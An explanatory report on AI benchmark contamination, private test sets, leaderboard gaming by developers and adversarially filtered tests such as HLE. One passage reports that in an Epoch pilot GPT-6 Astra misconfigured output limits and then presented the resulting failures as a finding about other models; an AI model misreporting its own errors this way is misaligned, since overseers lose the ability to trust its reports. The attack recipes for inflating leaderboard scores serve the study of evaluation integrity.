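Each model attempted every original task four times and every altered task twice. If we treat the attempts as independent, each drop has a standard error of about 4 points. The drops are too large to be due to chance, but the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. We therefore can't tell from the rerun which model is more overfitted.

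It also lacks a clean control. An agent that repeats a learned solution will fail when the requirement changes, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had already done this with the hidden rules of Terminal-Bench. But an unusual requirement also adds another way to fail, even for an agent that has never seen the original. Without such an agent's results on both versions, we can't tell how many of the 13 to 16 points come from overfitting.

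DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects concerned, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. A model therefore can't have learned the fixes from a project's public history, the way models did with SWE-bench Verified. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro did learn something specific to the original tasks, they probably learned it from copies of DeepSWE or from training tasks made to resemble it.

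A similar comparison exists for office work. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-written data, extended it with held-out tasks and published scores on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Held-out tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
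| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 comes last on the original tasks and first on the new ones, whereas image classifiers mostly kept their rankings when the test changed. No model here is known to be free of contamination, but we can use Fable 5 as a stand-in for the control because its score dropped least. The other four dropped 9 to 14 points more than it did. If Fable 5's original score was inflated, the true excess is larger.

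The excess could also be smaller, or have nothing to do with overfitting. The new tasks may cover a different mix of work that suits Fable 5 better, and harder tasks may bring out real differences between models that the original test understated. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks fall short. The change in ranking is a good reason to distrust small differences on the original GDPval, but weaker evidence that any particular developer trained for it.

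Tests built from variants can also make a model look brittle when it is only slightly unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 simple prompts in families of four related questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of single prompts correctly, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, would get all four right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), so most of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one, and we don't need memorization to explain it. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

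### Problems newer than the model

A contest held after a model's training cutoff provides new problems without anyone having to write a replica of the test, and the model can't have learned the answers in advance. Difficulty still varies from year to year, but human contestants work on the same problems, so unusually low scores from the best teams show that a set was hard.

Kelly and colleagues cite one such result, Google DeepMind's gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. The problems were new, so memorized answers can't explain the result. However, contest problems follow familiar conventions, and a model may have trained on thousands of older ones. The result is strong evidence of skill at contest programming but weaker evidence of skill at other kinds of software work.

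Companies can also build tests from recent events. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's results on older software vulnerabilities might reflect exposure to them during training, so it tested whether the model could exploit vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026, the three months before the evaluation. Astra took control of the target software substantially more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's lead on older tests had come only from memorizing published vulnerabilities, it should have disappeared on this test.

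During the same evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. It can't have memorized published descriptions of them, so the result is evidence that it can exploit software. However, OpenAI built this test itself, and comparing two models on new items doesn't show how much exposure to the older items had inflated either model's earlier scores.

Unsolved research problems are an even stronger test, because there is no known answer to leak. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. They contrast this progress with the fact that models from the same companies still miscount objects in photographs.

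### Memorized items, narrow abilities and real jobs

When people say a model "only learned the test", they often mean one of three things. The model may have memorized test items. It may have a real ability that is narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. Or it may have the ability the benchmark measures but be unable to do a job that requires more. More than one of these can be true of the same model.

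| Pattern | Evidence for it | Models that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized items | The model reproduces items or hidden rules that were not in its input | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base; Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench; probably some Phi and Mistral models from 2024 |
| Ability narrower than the test's name | The model solves many items it can't have memorized, but does worse when the task changes | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding |
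| Ability that doesn't carry over to a job | The model does well on new problems, but its work falls short of an employer's standard | Leading Claude Fable and GPT-6 models |

Memorization is the easiest of the three to show, because a model that recites a test item word for word has almost certainly seen it. It is harder to work out how much memorization raised the score. Recalled details helped models pass faulty items on SWE-bench Verified, but ERNIE also solved most of the GSM8K items it had not recited.

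A narrow ability is harder to detect, and a new test built the same way as the original can miss it. Olmo 3's gains from rewritten MuSR puzzles extended to puzzles it had never seen, so its score would probably not have dropped on a fresh set of similar ones. Only a different kind of test meant to measure the same ability could show that the model had become good at MuSR but not at reasoning in general. GSM1k has the same limitation, since a model that passes it can solve short arithmetic problems written in the style of GSM8K but might still fail when the style changes.

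This is also a reasonable way to read a high score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions often described as PhD-level. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, is fairly sure that models that do well on it can also answer similar questions they haven't seen. This is his judgement, and he doesn't cite an experiment. Even if he is right, answering such questions is a small part of a scientist's work, so a model that scores well without memorizing any answers may still be unable to do that work.

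Coding benchmarks with the same label can test quite different work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, analysed 2,487 tasks from five of them. Three are supposed to test whether an agent can add a feature to a program:

- FEA-Bench asks the agent to add new components and supplies the names and descriptions of the functions to write.
- FeatBench asks for changes to existing functions and gives no such hints.
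- FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines from a working program and asks the agent to restore what they did.

Shayanfar and colleagues compared the benchmarks' reference solutions on how widely they spread across the program, how much code they added relative to what they removed, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. Agents tended to succeed on changes that were less spread out and touched less central code. A high score on small, local changes could therefore mislead a team that wants an agent to change the core of a large program, even if every item was new to the model.

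The gap between a benchmark and a job is clearest when an employer tries to give a model its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their output by the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in this first round, published in October 2026, and met 65% of the criteria on average.

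Epoch counts 65% as a failure because it would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the ones that take most of the effort, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. They generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks.

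In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Many benchmarks fix such settings in advance, so they can't test whether a model would make this error or catch it.

Newer models did not change the overall verdict in the next round, in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. The result shows that their benchmark scores, which may still be accurate, are a poor guide to whether Epoch could hand over these tasks without supervision. Epoch is a single small research organization, and a company with more routine work might get a different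 result.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was first released. Some of the increase may come from the better supporting software that the newer models ran with.

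Models are also taking over some work at Epoch that its average score doesn't capture. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their collection because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once a model can do them, only tasks that models still fail will remain, and the average could stay well below 100% even as models do more of the job.

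## Does keeping the test secret solve the problem?

A new test stays fresh only until its items become public. Evaluators can delay this by using a private test set, whose items they never publish and only they run. The announcement of a discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, made the optimistic claim that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model has never seen a benchmark. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, add an argument from economics. In one model of incentives, people spread their effort across several skills when they don't know how a score will weigh them, but can concentrate on the skills that raise the score most when the formula is published.

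Private test sets became more common in 2026. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, released a new version of its Intelligence Index that gives 60% of its weight to benchmarks with "private test sets or held-out answers". Held-out answers are the weaker protection, because a developer can still work out its own answers to the questions and train on them.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of all models in the new index on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the benchmark whose hidden rules it had reproduced in Qin and colleagues' probes. Artificial Analysis classes Kimi as an open-weight model, and no open-weight model scored above 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. We would expect this pattern if exposure to Terminal-Bench had helped Kimi there, but the two benchmarks test different work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

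### How evaluators run a private test

Several organizations may share the job of writing, storing and running a private test. Cognition, which makes coding agents, created the 132 private tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, and Artificial Analysis runs them in its own software. For CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, its developers revised the questions, and Artificial Analysis scores models on a private subset of 40.

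Most frontier models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send each question there, although it can keep the answer key and grade the answers itself. As Truong and colleagues point out, the developer could log each question, which might later end up in training data. Some developers, including OpenAI, offer access without this logging, but an evaluator can't easily verify that. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL, blocks models that may have seen its prompts in this way. A private set is therefore most trustworthy the first time an evaluator uses it on a developer's model.

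The US standards agency NIST avoids the problem in its tests of face recognition. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images it keeps private. Under the same arrangement, the developer of a frontier model would have to hand over the model or let the evaluator run the test on a machine the developer can't monitor.

Evaluators often publish a sample of the items so that outsiders can see what the test involves. If the public and private items are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them in training. Artificial Analysis adjusted the public sample of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, until models performed about the same on both parts, so a gap in a later model's scores would be evidence of such exposure. The public sample has to be fairly large for this comparison to work. With 12 public items, a score of 50% has a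 standard error of 14 points.

### What the scores give away

Even if no item leaks, the scores carry information about the answers. This is why Kaggle uses the two-part scoring described earlier. In its Photo Quality Prediction contest, for example, competitors received 12,000 test cases without the correct labels. Their scores on 3,600 of these appeared on a public leaderboard, and their scores on the other 8,400 decided the final ranking.

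Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a competitor could climb the public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no labels. A list of random answers will get about 50% right, give or take 0.8 points. The attacker submits 400 random lists, keeps the 200 or so that scored above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each label. The kept lists beat 50% by about 0.6 points on average on the leaderboard labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined list should score about 57% on the public leaderboard but still only 50% on the labels reserved for the final ranking.

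The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. Kaggle limits how often people may submit, which keeps k down. It also rounds scores to the fifth decimal place, but this is too fine to stop the attack, which still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 points in this example.

A developer can also inflate a score without any such scheme, simply by testing many variants of a model and reporting the best. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each has a 50% chance of getting any of 500 items right:

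- standard error of one score: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.24 points
- expected best of 27 independent scores: about 2.0 standard errors above the average
- expected gain from luck: about 4.5 points

The gain is smaller if the variants tend to fail the same items, as variants of one model usually do. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the gain would be half as large. A test with 5,000 items would reduce the original gain of 4.5 points to 1.4.

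### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. The prompts keep changing, so a developer can't memorize the test in advance, but developers could test several versions privately and choose which one to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The paper's conference version, whose abstract doesn't name the company, adds that the provider then released one model publicly, and it ranked second.

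Singh and colleagues tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a model under different names and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants raised the rating by about 50 points. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

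LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the two identical copies' ratings didn't really differ, because their confidence intervals overlapped, and that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimated that a provider would gain about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also denied having an unstated policy favouring large companies, saying that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity.

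LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck is plausible. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points above their average by chance. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above average, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and after 3,000 votes each, most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

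LMArena sees nothing wrong with developers selecting a variant that voters really do prefer. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the company called it a "positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable if the ranking is only meant to show what Arena's voters like. But the variant they prefer may be no better at mathematics or programming, and new votes from the same users won't reveal this.

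Private testing also gives developers more of the users' prompts, because a developer that serves its own model can collect every prompt sent to it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard doesn't represent the live site because it has a fixed set of 500 items and an AI judge. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps on a similar test, but not how much any company gained on Arena itself.

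Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once, to three, for example. LMArena proposed a milder rule. If a provider has tested more than ten variants in parallel, the published rating will be provisional until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the luck from the rating, but the provider could still hide its weaker results.

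### Two ways to limit what a leaderboard reveals

Researchers had already worked on the problem of repeated testing in 2015. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout, a hidden test set that people can consult many times without overfitting to it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. It scores a submission on both the open training data and the hidden holdout data.
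2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data, where no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. From 10,000 meaningless features, they selected 500 that happened to match the labels in both the training and holdout data, and combined them into one classifier. This classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout set reused this way. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, prevented this overfitting and gave a valid estimate. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover those settings.

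A language-model benchmark could apply Thresholdout by using its public half in place of the training data. But if models have memorized the public half, their scores on the two halves will differ nearly every time. Each time they differ, Thresholdout uses up some of its budget, so it would soon stop returning results.

Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, needs no training score. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% still shows as 70%, while one that scores 71.4% shows as 71%. The attacker who submits random lists now learns very little, because each improvement makes the next one less likely.

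In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, compared with √(k/n) for Kaggle's method, so extra submissions add far less error. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest. The rankings hardly changed, so the rule would have done honest competitors little harm. But little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay doesn't show how well the Ladder stops it.

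The Ladder is weaker against a competitor with many accounts, since each account gets its own first score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound on the number of test items needed for a given accuracy, which grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Submitting 27 model variants under separate names would cause the same problem. Even with a single account, the Ladder can't remove all the luck in a best-of-27 score. Testing the chosen variant on unused items can remove it, and Kaggle's second set of labels makes such a test possible.

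### FrontierMath and OpenAI

These rules protect a test only if the developer has to go through the evaluator to get a score. OpenAI had most of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI was involved. On December 20, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper that day thanked OpenAI for its support.

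*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

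Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

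Besiroglu had described the held-back set as "unseen" by OpenAI, which was misleading because Epoch AI was still finalizing the set and OpenAI was going to see its questions. Meanwhile, nobody outside OpenAI could confirm o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the held-back problems.

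Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a company could keep its promise not to train on the problems and still use them to guide development. It could run the benchmark on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, which a rival without the problems couldn't do. This is the repeated-submission problem with no limit on the number of attempts and no outsider who can count them. OpenAI denied that it had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3, and no evidence in the dispute contradicts this.

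Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose such arrangements publicly. It did not end OpenAI's access, and according to the current FrontierMath page, OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

### Do private tests saturate as fast as public ones?

Akhtar and colleagues found the four private benchmarks in their sample about as saturated as the public ones, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but four benchmarks are weak evidence for it. About 48% of the whole sample was saturated. If secrecy halved that rate to 24%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a large benefit could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small.

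Models can tie on a secret test because they have all learned to do the task, so the finding also doesn't show that secrecy fails to prevent memorization. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers may also adapt to a test's format without seeing its items, but their data can't separate this from real improvement. To find out whether secrecy prevents memorization, researchers would need to compare the same models on public and private items of equal difficulty.

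### Errors that outsiders can't find

The clearest drawback of a secret test is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI published only 12 of the original 350. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, which followed in June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so errors had affected 42% of the benchmark.

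If a third of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only about 67%, and readers of the leaderboard could not have known this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. Publishing a test lets people with no stake in the benchmark look for faults, although, as SWE-bench Verified showed, they may not find them quickly.

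Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions private while publishing the benchmark's design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They point to the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outside specialists also review how individual questions perform. Published specifications alone wouldn't have exposed FrontierMath's wrong answers, because finding them required working through the problems. Reviewers could have done that under a confidentiality agreement if they had been given access to the questions.

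An independent custodian would reduce the conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues consider NIST a good model because it has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI runs private tests and also sells training data to developers, so the data it sells may resemble its tests even if no test item leaks. Even a neutral custodian can make mistakes, so it too would need outside reviewers.

A published sample helps if the keeper chooses it at random. Since 42% of the problems had errors, a random sample of 12 would almost certainly have included a faulty one (the chance of including none is about 1 in 700), and a careful reader might have found it. A sample of unusually clean or simple problems would give false reassurance.

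Evaluators could also publish all the items after a fixed delay, once they have replaced them with new ones. Outsiders could then check the old answer keys and recalculate past scores. But they would find any errors only after people had relied on the results, and evaluators would have to keep paying experts to write new items.

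## Are tests built to defeat current models fairer or only harder?

Keeping a test secret doesn't stop models from learning to do its tasks, so the top scores can still bunch together. When they do, some designers build a harder test by choosing or writing items that existing models fail. Researchers call this adversarial construction, and the adversary is the model whose failures determine which items are included. A test built this way is bound to be hard for the models of its day, but this process may also select for traits unrelated to difficulty.

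### Four ways to make a test hard

One method starts from a large pool of items and removes the easy ones. For SWAG (2018) and its successor HellaSwag (2019), two multiple-choice tests of common sense, a text generator supplied wrong options and a model filtered out easy items. WinoGrande (2020) introduced a more general algorithm called AFLite. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe its steps:

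1. The adversary turns each item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Many simple classifiers each train on a random part of the items, then use those numbers to predict the answers to the rest.
3. Each item gets a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that are right.
4. The algorithm deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process until few items exceed a set threshold.

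People can also write new items to defeat a live model. In Adversarial NLI (2020), each item pairs a passage with a statement, and the model has to decide whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The writers saw at once whether the model had answered correctly, and had an incentive to make it fail. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on data that included the items collected so far. *Dynabench* (2021) made this procedure available for many tasks on an open website, and *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for setting up new ones.

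GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, selects questions by testing them on people. Experts write questions that other experts should be able to answer but skilled people from other fields should not, even with web access. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives scores of about 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, compared with 25% for guessing. According to *ATLAS* (2026), GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that passed the strictest version of both checks. GPQA isn't adversarial in the strict sense, because model failures don't decide which questions stay.

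Experts wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and first tried each one on several frontier models (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

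Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates and then to the final public and private sets. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test's leaderboard page, says the public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500 after outsiders reported errors and the organizers removed questions that a model could easily look up.

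Comparisons of frontier models mostly no longer use these tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy evaluations. SWAG, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI are in neither its current nor its legacy list, although Qin and colleagues still included WinoGrande when they probed base models in November 2026. The best score for the original HLE on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8%, so it isn't saturated in the usual sense.

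### Selection lowers the first score

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each item in a pool of 1,000. It fails about 700, and the designer keeps only those, so the model's score on the kept items is 0% in that round. If it takes the same 700 items again, it will solve about 210 and score about 30%, with no change in ability.

Suppose a better model arrives a year later with a 50% chance of solving any item. It seems to have gained 50 points over the 0% from the filtering round, but its real gain is 20 points.

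In practice, items differ in difficulty, so the filter also makes the test actually harder. Suppose the old model solves items in the easier half of the pool 60% of the time and never solves those in the harder half, while the new model solves 90% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half. The old model still averages 30%, but the filter keeps about 200 items from the easier half and all 500 from the harder half.

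| Model | Whole pool | Filtering round | Retest on kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 0% | 17% |
| New | 50% | not in the filter | 33% |

The gain is 33 points when measured from the filtering round, which is still too large, and 16 points when measured from the retest, slightly less than the real 20. Retesting the old model therefore removes the exaggerated progress in this example, but both models still score much lower than they do on the whole pool.

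HLE's organizers, Phan and colleagues, retested models on the finished exam and reported scores such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. They described the low scores as "partially by design" and attributed the correct answers to randomness in the models' output. They also warned that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

A reader who knew only the exam scores would badly underestimate how many expert questions the models of the time could answer. Only about 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the filter, because the models did well enough on the other 81% to block them. That 81% isn't any single model's score, since some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, and one model's success could be enough to reject a question.

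Scores then rose quickly. The top score in February 2026 was 38.3%, by Gemini 3 Pro, according to Good Judgment Open's forecasting question *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Artificial Analysis later recorded 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 text-only questions. Given how fast models had improved on GPQA and the ARC-AGI puzzles, Phan and colleagues thought a score above 50% was plausible by the end of 2025, but models passed that mark somewhat later.

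Luck in the filtering round can't explain much of this rise, because the early scores came from a retest and the later models played no part in the filter. Some of the rise could come from questions that happened to catch the older models' particular mistakes. The organizers could estimate that share by running old and new models on a random sample of the rejected questions. Contamination is another possible cause. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in Nature, lists later models separately because their developers had access to the questions.

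Selection also distorts measurements of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions would get about 100 wrong. On a test made of only those 100 questions, it would look overconfident, because it would still be 90% confident but score zero. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89% on HLE, and Phan and colleagues took errors of this size as a sign of hallucination. Some of the calibration error on HLE must come from selection, so it isn't a good estimate of how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions.

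Filtering a test can also bias the human scores used to describe it. GPQA Diamond keeps questions that experts answered correctly and non-experts mostly missed. Calculating human scores on Diamond from those same answers would make the experts look too strong and the non-experts too weak. A fair comparison would require a new group to take the test.

### The model in the filter does worst

Phang and colleagues tested whether filtering is unfair to the adversary. They applied AFLite to four datasets, using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, had the same three-way format as Adversarial NLI, and the other two were multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then trained all 18 models separately and scored them on the items that remained after filtering with each adversary.

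Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and filtering with stronger adversaries generally left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering by the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Random guessing would get 33%.

Filtering hurt the adversary, the pretrained model used to filter the test, more than it hurt other models. The adversary usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this reshuffling may be noise, because 18 models with scores between 35% and 45% can change places over a few items.

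Tests written by people showed a similar pattern. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large, and it scored well below chance on the items from those rounds. Guessing would have given a score of about 33%, so the lower score means the writers had found statements that reliably led this model to the wrong answer. Most of the other models scored near chance.

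The models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the effects may differ in size for current models. The bias itself should remain, because it comes from keeping the questions one model gets wrong and discarding those it gets right. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, as HLE does. This spreads the disadvantage among them, but a new model whose mistakes differ from theirs still has an advantage.

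### Whether the test still measures the named ability

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Bowman also worked on the study by Phang and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

Bowman and Dahl's main objection is that adversarial filtering narrows what a test covers. A reading test should cover everything that reading requires, including skills that current models have mastered. Filtering removes the items that test those skills and leaves a sample of the weak spots of the model used to filter them. A later model could then lose one of the mastered skills without its score dropping. Bowman and Dahl also point out that any model that makes errors would fail a test made up only of those errors, however good it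 was at the task.

They also worry that the filter favors models that differ from the adversary, even if they are no better. Suppose models A and B each reliably solve 300 of 1,000 items, and their successes overlap only by chance. If A is the adversary, the test keeps the 700 items that A fails. A then scores 0%, while B solves about 210 and scores about 30%. B appears to be a large advance, although the two models are equally good on the full pool. This gap would persist on a retest, unlike a gap caused by luck in the filtering round.

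Filtering remains attractive because comparing strong models on easy items is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Labelling 500,000 simple items ten times each would cost over $1 million, even assuming annotators work quickly. A filtered test can separate the same models with far fewer items, but it covers less of the ability being tested.

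*Dynabench*, which appeared in the same month as Bowman and Dahl's paper, argues for adversarial collection. Models now pass human scores on new benchmarks within a few years, and the paper hypothesizes that the field will progress faster if people keep writing items against the best current models over many rounds. Using a new adversary in each round partly answers the objection about models A and B, because the collection depends less on one model's mistakes. It doesn't restore coverage, since every round will lack items testing a skill that every adversary has mastered.

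Phang and colleagues summarize training experiments that give some support to both sides. Models trained on adversarially collected items did better on other adversarial tests but worse on ordinary data from other sources, which suggests that the items differ from normal examples of the task. However, models performed better when researchers collected the training items over many rounds.

Bowman and Dahl accept one adversarial format, a competition that compares several systems by how hard it is to write valid items that defeat each one. Every system faces people looking for its own weaknesses, so no single model is at a disadvantage. HLE's contributors made about 5.4 attempts for each question that defeated the models (70,000 divided by 13,000), which is a rough measure of this difficulty. If a comparable group of experts needed 50 attempts per question with current models, that would be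 evidence of progress that doesn't depend on which old questions survived.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions and found that one general factor explained most of the pattern in their answers. Subject labels accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in the main components. A model's chemistry score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of its ability in chemistry in particular. These questions are a minority of the exam, and the study doesn't show whether the filter caused this pattern.

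### Questions with wrong answers pass the filter

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. A filter that keeps only questions that models get wrong therefore keeps almost every question with a wrong key, while removing most of the sound ones.

Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts on HLE had a wrong answer key. All 3,500 could pass the filter, and they would then make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review. That share would grow as models improve. If the models had blocked 90% of the attempts instead of 81%, the same 3,500 questions would have made up half of the remainder.

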